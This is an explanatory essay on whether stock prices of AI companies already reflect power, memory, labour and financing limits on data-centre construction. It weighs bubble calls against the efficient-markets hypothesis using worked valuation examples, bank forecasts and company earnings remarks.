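# Do market prices already reflect the limits on data centre expansion? The efficient-markets case against bubble calls

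## What do the bubble call and the efficient-markets reply each claim?

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and their power and cooling equipment. Companies use data centres to train and run artificial intelligence, and they are now building them at a pace with few precedents. The four largest American builders, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, are known as hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that build their own data centres. They spent about $411 billion on capital goods of all kinds in 2025, and in July 2026 they told investors to expect $720 to $745 billion for 2026. These figures come from *AI Bubble*, a survey of the debate by two finance professors (Landoni and Wang, 2025, updated October 2026).

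It is fair to ask whether all the planned data centres can be built. In October 2026 the Swiss news site finews published *150 Reactors in Five Years* (2026), an interview with Laszlo Gömöri on the physical limits of AI investment. According to its summary, meeting the projected power demand of American data centres over five years could take the equivalent of 150 nuclear reactors. Some forecasters use facts like this to make a bubble call, a public prediction that AI shares must fall a long way.

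The reply from financial economics is that power shortages are public knowledge, and investors with billions at stake read the same reports as the forecasters. If those investors have already sold, or refused to pay more, then today's price already reflects the shortages, and they give no reason to expect a further fall.

### The bubble call

Set out in steps, the argument from physical limits runs like this:

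1. The prices of AI shares assume that companies will build a certain amount of data-centre capacity by a certain time.
2. Physical and economic limits rule that build-out out.
3. Investors have not allowed for this.
4. So the prices will fall.

The bubble argument depends on its claim about what investors expect, though forecasters spend most of their effort on showing that the build-out is impossible. If investors already expect far fewer data centres than companies have announced, the shortages could be as bad as forecasters think and prices might still not move.

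In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Servaas Storm (2025) gave four reasons why the boom must end.

Storm first argues that customers will never pay enough to justify the more than $5 trillion the industry plans to spend between 2026 and 2030. He cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that the industry would need $650 billion a year, in perpetuity, to earn a 10 per cent return. Costs are also rising. The price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025, but a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens in 2021 to around 22,000 in 2025. Cheap Chinese models keep American firms from charging more. Storm gets some figures wrong. He puts 5 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at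 about 4 million people, when it is 40 million, and in one passage he applies JPMorgan's $650 billion estimate for the whole industry to OpenAI alone. These errors don't remove the doubt about revenue, though nobody can put a firm number on it. When Landoni and Wang applied two published methods to the hyperscalers' spending plans for 2026, one gave a required annual revenue of $261 billion and the other $879 billion.

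AI companies also cannot pay for the build-out from what they earn, so they must borrow. JPMorgan estimates that they will need to raise about $1.5 trillion in investment-grade bonds over five years. Much of the borrowing goes through special purpose vehicles, separate companies that keep the debt off the parent's balance sheet. The borrowed money pays for chips that may be obsolete within two or three years, quite possibly before the borrowers have repaid the debt.

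Storm's third reason is that physical limits will slow construction. A very large data centre now takes about two years to build, and he expects that to rise to seven or more. Makers of gas turbines have to recover the cost of a new factory over two or three decades and doubt that demand from AI will last that long, so they expand slowly. Storm expects similar delays from makers of transformers, switchgear and copper wire, along with a shortage of electricians and long waits for permits and grid connections.

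Finally, Storm argues that making models larger brings diminishing returns, so AI products will stay too unreliable for serious work. This argument has aged worst, because it relies on tests of systems from 2025 and earlier, and today's models are far better. In one of those tests, programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them.

Storm does not reconcile his revenue argument, which predicts "massive overcapacity" and a price war, with his argument that companies cannot build the capacity in time. Both predictions could come true if the data centres are finished late and all at once. Until then, a shortage benefits anyone who already owns a working data centre, which is why Landoni and Wang count physical limits as a point against the fear of overbuilding.

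Storm has less to offer on whether investors have already allowed for any of this. Three of his four reasons concern companies that spend too much, and the fourth, slow construction, concerns companies that cannot spend as fast as they would like. None of these is by itself a reason to think that shares are overpriced, since investors who expect waste can mark the shares down in advance. His evidence on prices is mainly the CAPE ratio, which compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The ratio has risen above 30 six times since 1871, and the five earlier spells all ended in falls of 20 per cent or more. But the current spell began in December 2023, two years before Storm wrote, and Landoni and Wang give a reading of 41 for 1 October 2026, so anyone who took 30 as a signal to sell has waited a long time for a fall.

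Storm also reports that more than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey of November 2025 thought AI shares were in a bubble, and that Meta's shares fell 11 per cent when it announced higher spending on AI. He presents these as signs that the boom is weakening, but they are just as good evidence that professional investors had heard the case against the boom and that some were acting on it.

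Some bubble calls rest on arguments other than limits on power and permits. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, bases his on the ratio of the total value of American shares to national output, and on doubts that today's AI leaders will hold the kind of monopoly that made Microsoft rich. He says he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble twenty years ago. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) ties the bubble's bursting to the point when scarcity turns to surplus, nearly the opposite of the argument from physical limits.

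### What a price contains

A share is a claim on future income. Its fundamental value is the income that investors can expect from it, discounted (marked down) for the wait and the risk:

P = E(D₁)/(1 + r) + E(D₂)/(1 + r)² + E(D₃)/(1 + r)³ + …

Here P is the value today, D₁ is the dividend in one year's time, D₂ is the dividend a year later, and so on. E means "expected", an average weighted by probability. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require, held constant for simplicity. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, shows where the formula comes from. A buyer pays for next year's dividend plus next year's resale price, which in turn depends on the dividend and resale price a year later. Repeating this substitution leaves only dividends if the resale price in the far future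 is worth nothing in today's money, which amounts to assuming that there is no bubble.

Take an invented company that will make a single payment of $110 a share, whose investors require 10 per cent a year:

- Payment in one year: 110 ÷ 1.10 = $100.
- Payment in two years: 110 ÷ 1.10² = about $91.

A year's delay costs the shareholder 9 per cent, which is unpleasant but a long way from ruin.

Now suppose nobody knows whether the delay will happen, and investors put the odds at even. The share trades at about $95.50, halfway between the two values. The delay is then "priced in", meaning that the price already allows for it in proportion to its probability and its effect on future profits. If the company later confirms the delay, the price drops by about $4.50 rather than the full $9. If everybody had been certain of the delay from the start, the price would not drop at all. So a priced-in risk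 can still hurt shareholders when it comes true, but somebody who knew only the odds could not have expected to profit by selling. Good news can be priced in too. Dubach (2026), in *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year*, points out that real demand for AI can go together with disappointing returns if investors have already paid for the growth.

### The efficient-markets reply

The efficient-markets hypothesis is the claim that prices reflect available information, so nobody can expect to use that information to beat the market after allowing for risk. Prices come to reflect information through competition between traders. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, traders who notice a sign of higher future value that the price does not yet reflect will buy, pushing the price up until it does. Bad news leads traders to sell, which pushes the price down.

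How much information? Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, the paper that organised the field, distinguished three forms:

- **Weak form:** prices reflect everything in the record of past prices, so studying charts earns nothing extra.
- **Semi-strong form:** prices reflect all public information, such as earnings announcements and, in the present case, published delivery times for turbines.
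- **Strong form:** prices reflect even what only insiders know.

Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. He also called the hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis", a benchmark he did not expect to be literally true. He saw that researchers cannot test it by itself, because they must first assume what return investors require. A failed test may only show that this assumption was wrong (the joint-hypothesis problem).

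Applied to data centres, the reply has four steps of its own:

1. The limits on building are public.
2. Well-informed investors study them and trade on what they learn.
3. Their trading moves prices until the information no longer offers an expected profit.
4. So it is probably false that investors have not allowed for the limits.

Someone who accepts this can still agree with Storm about turbines and grid connections. They also don't have to think AI shares are safe, since the shares may fall on news that nobody has yet. The semi-strong form of the hypothesis is enough for this argument, because the bubble caller cites published facts.

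Market efficiency does not require investors to agree, either. Morningstar's *GQG* reports that GQG Partners, which manages $160 billion, believes the boom will give way to a bust. Fama held that such disagreement is not in itself inefficiency, unless some investors can consistently make better judgements of the information than those reflected in the market price. A forecaster who expects prices to fall because of a known power shortage is in effect claiming to do this, and although the claim may be correct, counting reactors does not establish it.

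T. Rowe Price, an asset manager, mentions people who hold a cruder version of the reply, that there cannot be a bubble precisely because everyone is talking about one. This does not follow, because a widely discussed worry affects prices only when people trade on it, and traders may give it too little weight. The better version of the reply is also most open to challenge where it assumes that people trade on what they know. Betting against a share usually means short selling, which is selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls, and this is costly and risky enough to keep some well-informed people out.

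### What counts as a bubble

In this dispute, a bubble is best understood as a price well above the value of the income that investors can expect from the asset. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) collects several competing definitions. Joseph Stiglitz defines a bubble as a price that is high today only because investors think it will be higher tomorrow. Investors can sustain such a price without being foolish. If they require a 10 per cent return, paying $20 above an asset's fundamental value is worthwhile as long as they expect that excess to grow to $22 next year. Behavioural economists look for overconfidence and for people who project recent gains into the future. Followers of Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger look for a credit boom, while econometricians test whether prices are growing explosively.

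What a forecaster has to show depends on how they define a bubble. Storm's pages on borrowing would support the claim of a bubble in Minsky's sense even if share prices turned out to be reasonable. Wang and Chen doubt that AI is a single case. They find bubble-like pricing in some layers, such as private model developers and speculative data-centre projects, but they also find that earnings substantially support prices at the largest listed infrastructure firms.

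Fama defines a bubble more strictly, as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" (quoted in Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018), and denies that bubbles in this sense exist. In a passage reproduced by Findependence Hub's *Define “Bubble”*, Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Fama, replies that much depends on whether "predictable" means being able to name the date of the decline.

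### Three claims that people run together

A good deal of the quarrel comes from treating these as one:

- The build-out will be slower than the companies have announced.
- AI share prices are too high.
- AI share prices will fall by a given date.

The invented company shows how the claim about building can be true while both claims about prices are false. Suppose the company says it will pay $110 next year. Investors have read about the turbine queue, so they expect the payment in two years and pay $91 for the share. The payment then comes a year late. The forecaster correctly predicted the delay, but the price already reflected it. Anyone who sold the share short at $91 would have seen it rise to $100 over the following year as the payment drew nearer.

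Prices can also stay too high for years, and it is hard to predict when they will fall. Landoni and Wang recall that Julian Robertson recognised that technology stocks were overpriced in the late 1990s but closed his fund just before the boom ended. Michael Burry, who had bet against Nvidia, wound up his fund in 2025, complaining that his estimate of value was "not in sync with the markets". Storm prudently names no date and writes only that all bubbles pop "at some point", so his prediction cannot be proved wrong by any particular date.

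A later fall in the price also doesn't prove that the earlier price was too high. The share at $95.50 drops as soon as the company confirms its delay, but $95.50 was the right price while the chance of a delay was even.

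## What limits data centre building, and who already knows?

The efficient-markets reply starts from the factual claim that the limits on building are public and well-resourced investors study them. This is easy to check, because companies that run into the limits have to explain themselves to shareholders every three months.

### Electricity and the equipment that supplies it

People in the industry measure a data centre by the power it needs. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Grid Cannot Keep Pace With Compute*, that was 17 per cent more than in 2024, and data centres focused on AI grew by 50 per cent.

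Investors often cite an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley of the power shortage facing American data centres to 2028. According to an August explanation of the estimate by The Motley Fool (2026), a website for private investors, these data centres will need about 68 GW between 2026 and 2028. Projects already under construction account for 15 GW, and the grid can supply another 15 GW from available or contracted capacity, which leaves a gap of 38 GW.

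The grid cannot fill much of this gap in time, because a new connection takes five to seven years in some parts of the country. Developers who wait may still not get enough power. S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2026) reported projections that some of the largest American grid operators will be dozens of gigawatts short of demand within ten years.

Developers who cannot wait often build their own generators on site, usually gas-fired, and so join the queue for turbines. Turbine makers are in no hurry to shorten that queue, for the reasons Storm gave. A site with its own power station also still needs transformers, which change the voltage of the supply and are scarce too.

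The figure of 150 reactors in five years, which finews put in its headline, is less new than it sounds. *Powering AI*, McKinsey's state-by-state study of the American grid, puts the current rate of building at almost 30 GW a year, which over five years comes to nearly 150 GW, or 150 large reactors. McKinsey drew a very different conclusion from it, that overbuilding is unlikely and that the greater near-term risk for power companies may be building too little.

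### Memory, workers and money

High-bandwidth memory feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, reports that the IEA expects this memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Prices have risen sharply. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), finance chief Colette Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory". She told investors to expect Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 75 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent within two quarters. She also expected supply, which CIO Dive took to mean memory in particular, to limit Nvidia at least until the end of its 2028 financial year, in January 2028.

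Manufacturers then have to mount the memory and processor in one package. Few companies can do this at scale, so packaging can delay deliveries even when both parts are ready. Nvidia gave no separate figure for packaging.

Construction labour is harder to measure. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, mentioned it on the August call without giving a number. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, described research in which Synergy Research, the property firm JLL and the Uptime Institute also named the workforce as a constraint. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. Higher wages can bring trained electricians to a site much sooner, though mostly by taking them from somewhere else.

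Money is another limit. Huang put the cost of one gigawatt of data centre at $60 billion, so filling Morgan Stanley's 38 GW gap with working data centres would cost about $2.3 trillion. According to the credit-rating agency Moody's, the six largest builders (the four hyperscalers already named, plus Oracle and CoreWeave) will spend roughly $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, and have signed leases worth more than $1.2 trillion (Fortune, 2026). Kress said that the leading AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. Nvidia has therefore invested nearly $50 billion in them and arranged with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Morgan Stanley expects bond markets to supply only part of what the builders need, and private credit (loans from investment funds) to supply about $800 billion through 2028.

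Finance can loosen or tighten within weeks, much faster than anyone can build a substation. It is also the one limit that investors set themselves. If they lose confidence and AI shares fall, money becomes scarcer and companies build fewer data centres. A fall in share prices could therefore cause some of the shortfall that forecasters give as the reason prices will fall.

### What investors can find out

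Anybody can read company filings and listen to earnings calls. On Nvidia's August call, Kress forecast that the company's revenue would grow by about 70 per cent in its 2028 financial year (roughly calendar 2027) and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100 per cent. Huang added that customers now have to secure land, power and "shell" (the building without its computers) two or three years ahead.

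Nvidia's supply commitments rose in three months from $119 billion to $279 billion, mainly for memory, according to Kress's written remarks on the results, quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge*. By November they had reached $390 billion, Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases that run for up to 20 years, and Jon Peddie Research notes that some of them begin as late as the 2033 financial year. A company makes commitments this large because it expects its customers to have somewhere to install the chips, but the commitments also add to the damage if it is wrong. Duprey (2026), in *Wall Street May Have Lost $2.5 Trillion*, stresses that Nvidia has committed to buying components while some of the buildings for its chips exist only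 as plans.

Duprey takes Nvidia's managers to mean that the constraint lies outside the company's own factories. The transcript is less clear. An analyst from Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the constraints, suggesting power and buildings, memory, and chip manufacturing. Huang declined, saying "our entire supply chain is challenged". Investors therefore knew that several limits existed, but not which one was holding Nvidia back. The difference matters to them because a memory shortage and a building shortage would help and hurt different companies.

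Other companies have been just as open. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, said that "land, power and shell are major constraints and dictate timing". According to Duprey, he also declined to promise that all of the 30 GW under discussion would go into production in 2027 and 2028. Sterling reports that Microsoft forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the September quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside firms were late with capacity. This is good evidence that construction is running behind. The effect on Microsoft's shareholders is less clear, because the company went without computing capacity it could have sold but also kept about $5 billion for now.

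Bank research gives investors industry-wide estimates, which company filings lack. Banks send it to clients first, though the press often has the main numbers the same day. In one openly published forecast, Goldman Sachs expects American data centres' demand for power to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. Analysts also tell clients which shares to buy because of the shortage. One Investing.com report was headlined *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025), and by August 2026 The Motley Fool was recommending makers of turbines, electrical gear and cooling equipment to the general public. Hedge funds are unlikely to have overlooked a shortage that was already the basis for such public share tips.

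A large investor can also buy specialist data. 451 Research, a part of S&P Global, tracks the power supplied to different kinds of data centre. Grid operators publish lists of projects that have applied for a connection, and commercial satellite images show whether a building site has foundations, cooling units or a substation. A fund with billions of dollars in AI shares can easily afford all this, but it still has to interpret the data. Connection lists overstate demand because developers apply in several places for a project they mean to build once, and a satellite image of a finished hall does not show whether the owner has a contract for power.

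Companies keep some information about these limits private. On 20 October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails from August about Early Rack Receipt, a process for accepting racks (cabinets full of computers) before their final sites are ready. According to Sterling's account, the emails put the value of such racks at about $5 billion, with roughly $3 billion more to come each month. An Amazon spokesperson said keeping hardware near the sites was best practice. The company has not disclosed how many racks are in storage or how long they have waited. Some Amazon employees therefore knew about the early deliveries for about two months before investors did, and investors still have only part of the information. This does not contradict the efficient-markets reply, which does not cover secret information. But it means that even a well-resourced investor will usually learn of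 delays at particular sites late, and sometimes from press reports.

### How large, how soon and for how long

Knowing that a limit exists is easier than pricing it. Investors also need to know how large it is, when it will take effect and how quickly companies will find ways around it. In the invented company from the previous section, a one-year delay made the share worth $91, and a two-year delay would make it worth about $83. Investors who correctly expected a delay, but thought it would last one year instead of two, would therefore overpay by about a tenth.

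Morgan Stanley's estimates of the American power shortfall give an idea of how uncertain its size is. The net figures, unlike the gross ones, account for "time to power" solutions, the bank's name for ways of getting electricity without the usual grid connection.

| When published | Period | Gross shortfall | Net shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | through 2028 | 44 GW | about 13 GW |
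| December 2025 | 2025 to 2028 | 47 GW | not given |
| August 2026 | 2026 to 2028 | 38 GW | not given |
| October 2026 | through 2028 | not given | 32 GW |

The first row comes from Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* and the last from Reuters via Sterling. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*, on the bank's own website, gives another figure, a shortfall of about 49 GW against demand of 74 GW. If "net" meant the same thing both times, the net shortfall grew to about two and a half times its earlier size in less than a year, although the shortage was public knowledge throughout.

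The reason seems to be that demand grew faster than the workarounds. If 13 GW was 20 per cent of what data centres needed, the total need was about 65 GW. The October estimate of 34 per cent implies a total of about 94 GW. The comparison is rough, since the two estimates may cover different periods.

Specialists have also underestimated demand. In June 2025, 451 Research forecast that American data centres would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of that year, but they needed 64.4 GW (S&P Global, 2026). The firm has since raised its 2030 forecast from 117 GW to 183 GW.

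Analysts' figures differ even for the recent past. Goldman Sachs's 31 GW for 2025 is less than half of 451 Research's 64.4 GW. Much of the gap must come from different definitions. The IEA's 485 terawatt-hours works out at an average of only 55 GW for the entire world, so 451 Research is probably counting the power that sites can draw rather than their average use. Its total also includes data centres that mine cryptocurrency. A forecaster who combines one firm's demand figure with another's supply figure can get a shortage of almost any size.

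Investors can also overestimate the limit. Before Nvidia's August earnings call, analysts expected the company's revenue to grow by 44 per cent in the 2028 financial year (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia forecast 70 per cent, even after allowing for the shortages, and its shares rose by more than 5 per cent in after-hours trading as managers discussed the results. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company raised the forecast to about 75 per cent in November. The argument from physical limits requires investors to be too optimistic, but these analysts were too pessimistic, whether they had underestimated supply or demand.

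Nvidia did little better at forecasting its own next quarter. It forecast revenue of $108 billion, give or take 2 per cent, and reported $115.8 billion. Some of the difference may be deliberate, because companies like to set forecasts they can beat. Still, Nvidia missed by 7 per cent over three months despite having agreements throughout its supply chain, so outsiders should not expect to forecast accurately over three years.

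The speed of the workarounds is probably the hardest thing to judge. Neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing and often borrow heavily to build it, had about 3 GW of capacity running on Nvidia's systems at the end of 2025, and Nvidia expects them to have 8 GW by the end of 2026. Better chips also help, because they get more computing from a limited supply of electricity. Nvidia says its new Vera Rubin system does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the one before it. Customers may get much less than the manufacturer's figure, but even a threefold gain would let a company do three times the work with the same power once it had replaced its old machines. Forecasts that count only gigawatts will also miss that Nvidia earns more from each one, about $40 billion with the new system against $25 billion with the old.

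### What an outsider might still know

An outside forecaster is unlikely to have found a limit that investors have missed altogether. In November 2025 an analyst at the Swiss bank UBS asked Huang whether power, finance, memory or chip manufacturing would be the biggest bottleneck. Huang replied that they were all solvable constraints, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift. GMT8 Press reported that participants at a Morgan Stanley summit at about the same time warned of shortages of power, labour and equipment, with the greatest danger in 2027 and 2028, as well as political risks.

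People who work on one part of data centre building can know things that market prices don't yet reflect. An engineer who installs turbines, or a county planning officer, may know of a delay months before it appears in any filing. But they usually know about only a few sites, and a bubble call is a claim about hundreds. Investment funds also pay such people for interviews.

An outsider might do better by considering how the limits combine. A data centre needs all its inputs at once. If it needs five, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. An analyst who follows only one input will see a modest risk. Banks tend to divide their analysts by industry, so investors could conceivably have allowed for each risk separately but not for the combination. However, the risks are not really independent, and Morgan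 Stanley's researchers cover power, chips and credit together.

Forecasters can easily overestimate the combined effect of several limits by adding up the shortages. If 100 sites are planned, with enough power for 70 and enough memory for 80, then 70 can open as long as the memory goes to sites that have power. A forecaster who subtracts both shortages, 30 and 20, from the total will predict only 50.

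The speed of the workarounds is the most promising point on which to disagree with the market, since Morgan Stanley's own view of it has changed so much. A forecaster who expects a net shortfall of 50 GW in 2028 instead of 32 GW, because the turbines for on-site power will arrive late, may well know something that most investors do not. That forecaster would still have to work out how large a shortfall is already priced into shares, and a bank's published estimate is only a rough guide.

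## What would prices look like if they already allowed for the limits?

Analysts can calculate the share price that different expected delays would produce, then check which of those delays fit the actual price. They can't tell from the price alone how much delay buyers expect.

### The odds behind a price

Suppose a company plans data centres that would be worth $100 a share if they all opened on schedule. Investors require a return of 10 per cent a year. They think the data centres may open two years late, or that the company may cancel two-fifths of the plan and lose two-fifths of the value. A forecaster who has studied the queue for turbines is more pessimistic.

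| Outcome | Value of a share | Investors' odds | Forecaster's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $100 | 50% | 20% |
| Two years late | $83 | 30% | 40% |
| Partly cancelled | $60 | 20% | 40% |
| Expected value | | $87 | $77 |

A two-year delay reduces the value to $100 ÷ 1.10² = $82.64, a loss of about 17 per cent for shareholders. Weighting the three values by the investors' odds gives a price of about $87 before anything has gone wrong.

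If the forecaster's odds are right, the share is worth $77 and ought to fall by 11 per cent. The forecaster could profit from that, but only because those odds are more accurate than the market's. Investors learn nothing from hearing about the turbine queue, since they already think it as likely as not that something will go wrong. Even a forecaster who knew that the data centres would open exactly two years late could expect a fall of only 5 per cent, from $87 to $83.

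The price alone does not show what odds investors give each outcome. A price of $87 would also be right if they saw a 67 per cent chance of success, a 33 per cent chance of partial cancellation and no chance of a delay. It would still be right if they saw a 76 per cent chance of a two-year delay and no chance of cancellation. A forecaster describing what "the market" believes about construction therefore needs other evidence, such as analysts' published forecasts.

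The 17 per cent loss is in the value of the income. Shareholders lose more if the company has already borrowed and spent the money. Suppose it has borrowed $60 a share to build data centres whose income is worth $100 a share, leaving shareholders $40. A two-year delay cuts the value of the income to $83 but does not reduce the debt, so shareholders are left with about $23, a loss of 43 per cent. Forecasters who expect long delays therefore have a better case against heavily indebted neoclouds than against Microsoft.

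### Why a shortage can raise profits

If the whole industry is late, rather than just one company, computing becomes scarce and customers bid up its price. The effect on revenue then depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity customers buy when the price rises by 1 per cent.

Take a constant elasticity of −0.5, which means that customers cut back only half as fast as the price rises. The quantity sold is then proportional to 1/√P, where P is the price. If the industry builds a fifth less capacity than planned, the price has to rise until customers want only 0.8 of the original quantity:

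- Price: 1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56 times the original.
- Revenue: 0.8 × 1.56 = 1.25 times the original.

The industry builds a fifth less and takes in a quarter more. It also saves the cost of the missing data centres.

Individual companies fare very differently. Suppose two companies each planned 50 units of capacity, but one finishes all 50 and the other only 30, leaving the industry a fifth short. The first company's revenue rises by 56 per cent. The second company's revenue falls by only 6 per cent, because the higher price nearly makes up for its missing capacity.

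With an elasticity of −2, the same shortage would reduce the industry's revenue by 11 per cent. Nobody has a dependable estimate of AI's actual elasticity. Storm's figures show that businesses used far more tokens as they became cheaper, which suggests that demand is quite elastic over several years, though the models also improved a great deal in that time. In the short run, customers who have built AI into their work probably can't cut back as easily. Customers with long fixed-price contracts may not pay more until the contracts end.

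The American memory manufacturer Micron sold less and earned more in the fourth quarter of 2025. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports that Micron shipped about 4 per cent less memory than in the quarter before, while its average price rose by about 17 per cent and its revenue by 12.4 per cent. These figures don't give the elasticity of demand, because demand was also growing, but they show that a company can ship less during a shortage and still please its shareholders.

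Economists call this extra profit a scarcity rent, because it goes to the owner of something whose supply cannot be increased quickly. If buildings and power are the main constraint, the owners of finished data centres collect it. If memory is the tightest input, much of the money goes to memory makers instead, and Nvidia's forecast of a lower gross margin suggests that some already does. Companies that have bought chips but have nowhere to plug them in lose out, as do customers outside AI who need the same parts. In July 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce reported in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* that makers of computers and smartphones were reaching the limit of what they could afford to pay for memory.

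A forecast that "the limits will bring down AI shares" lumps all these companies together.

### Do the limits prevent overbuilding?

Landoni and Wang, who teach at the China Europe International Business School, argue that the limits may keep the industry from building more data centres than customers need, because they prevent even a rich company from building as fast as it would like. They add that this does not guarantee a profit on the data centres that do get built.

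Some evidence supports the view that the limits prevent overbuilding. Because contractors were late, Microsoft left about $5 billion unspent in the September quarter, and unspent money can't add to a surplus. But the limits have slowed construction more than they have slowed spending. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about 78 per cent more in 2026 than they did in 2025, and Amazon has taken delivery of billions of dollars' worth of racks before their sites were ready. Chips lose value in storage, so a company can waste a lot of money without adding to any surplus of computing.

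The protection also ends when the limits do. GE Vernova, the largest American maker of gas turbines, plans to raise its output to 24 GW a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are opening new memory factories. If the turbines, memory and delayed buildings become available together towards the end of the decade, capacity could jump just as customers have learned to manage with less of it.

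The argument is therefore quite good for about the next two years and much weaker after that. It also depends on demand. Limits that hold the industry to 70 data centres instead of 100 prevent a surplus if customers need 90, but not if they need 50.

### Working back from a price

A reverse valuation takes the market price as given and solves for the growth that would justify it. An analyst can then compare that growth with what companies can physically build.

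Nvidia is a convenient example. On 19 October 2026 its shares cost about 18 times the profit that analysts expected over the following twelve months, according to Landoni and Wang. (Chip shares in general had by then fallen about 24 per cent from their June highs.) Assume that shareholders receive all the profit in cash, that profit grows at a yearly rate g for four years after the first, and that it then grows by 3 per cent a year for ever. With a required return of r, the growth rate has to satisfy:

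18 = 1/(1 + r) + (1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … + (1 + g)⁴/(1 + r)⁵ + [1.03 × (1 + g)⁴/(r − 0.03)]/(1 + r)⁵

The last term is the value of everything after the fifth year. If investors require a 10 per cent return, g is about 10 per cent, far below Nvidia's growth rate at the time.

Converting this into gigawatts also requires assumptions about Nvidia's first-year revenue and its revenue per gigawatt. Its August forecast of $108 billion for one quarter amounts to $432 billion a year, and the company expected rapid growth, so $600 billion is a reasonable round figure for the first twelve months. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia earns from its newest system, $600 billion would cover equipment for 15 GW of data centres. The table gives the amount that Nvidia would have to sell in the fifth year, which ends in October 2031.

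| Required return | Growth in profit, per year | Sales in year five, same profit margin | Sales in year five, margin down by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 15 GW | 19 GW |
| 10% | 10% | 22 GW | 28 GW |
| 12% | 19% | 30 GW | 37 GW |

Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 25 GW more power in 2027 than in 2026, so Nvidia sales of 22 GW worldwide four years later do not look outlandish. Some of Nvidia's chips will also replace old ones in buildings that already have power. But Nvidia has to share the available electricity with its rivals, and Broadcom alone was discussing 30 GW for 2027 and 2028. Nvidia sales of 37 GW a year, on top of its rivals' sales, would be much harder to accommodate.

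The growth needed to justify the price depends more on the required return than on anything an engineer could measure. Increasing that return from 8 to 12 per cent raises the necessary growth from zero to 19 per cent a year, and reasonable investors differ by that much. The first year's profit also matters. If analysts have overestimated it by a fifth, the share costs 22.5 times profit, and the growth needed at a 10 per cent return rises from 10 to 17 per cent. A forecaster could fairly challenge the October price on any of these grounds, but the price did not depend on a plainly impossible build-out.

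The same method gives a more alarming but less reliable answer for the AI industry as a whole. Dubach cites an estimate, which he attributes to Goldman Sachs, that the AI build-out could bring in $9 trillion of revenue and so create $35 trillion of market value, at a profit margin of 20 per cent and a share price of 22 times earnings. (Those figures actually give $39.6 trillion.) He adds that share prices had already risen to reflect about $24 trillion of it. At the same margin and multiple, $24 trillion implies yearly revenue of $5.5 trillion ($24 trillion ÷ 22 ÷ 0.20). A margin of 15 per cent would raise that to $7.3 trillion, and one of 25 per cent would lower it to $4.4 trillion.

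Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated in October that a gigawatt of AI data centre must bring in $15 billion a year to cover its running costs, depreciation and cost of capital, a figure Landoni and Wang cite. Dividing $5.5 trillion by $15 billion gives about 365 GW, twice what 451 Research expects all American data centres to need in 2030. That is probably more than the prices require, because $15 billion is the least that the data centre's owner has to earn, while the $5.5 trillion presumably includes sales of chips and software as well. If each gigawatt supported $45 billion of sales across the industry, about 120 GW would be enough.

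### What buyers pay for power, turbines and memory

Share prices reflect so many things that the effect of one shortage is hard to isolate, but some other markets price the scarce item itself.

PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves 67 million people. It holds auctions in which power stations commit to being available in a future year and some large customers commit to cutting their use when asked. The winners receive a fixed payment for each megawatt. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that this payment rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 and $325 for 2028/29. The total, price multiplied by quantity, was $2.2 billion for 2024/25 and $16.4 billion for 2028/29.

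The latest price would have been even higher without a cap that PJM and the state governors had agreed on and the federal energy regulator had approved. When PJM simulated the auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 across most of its territory and the total was $29.7 billion.

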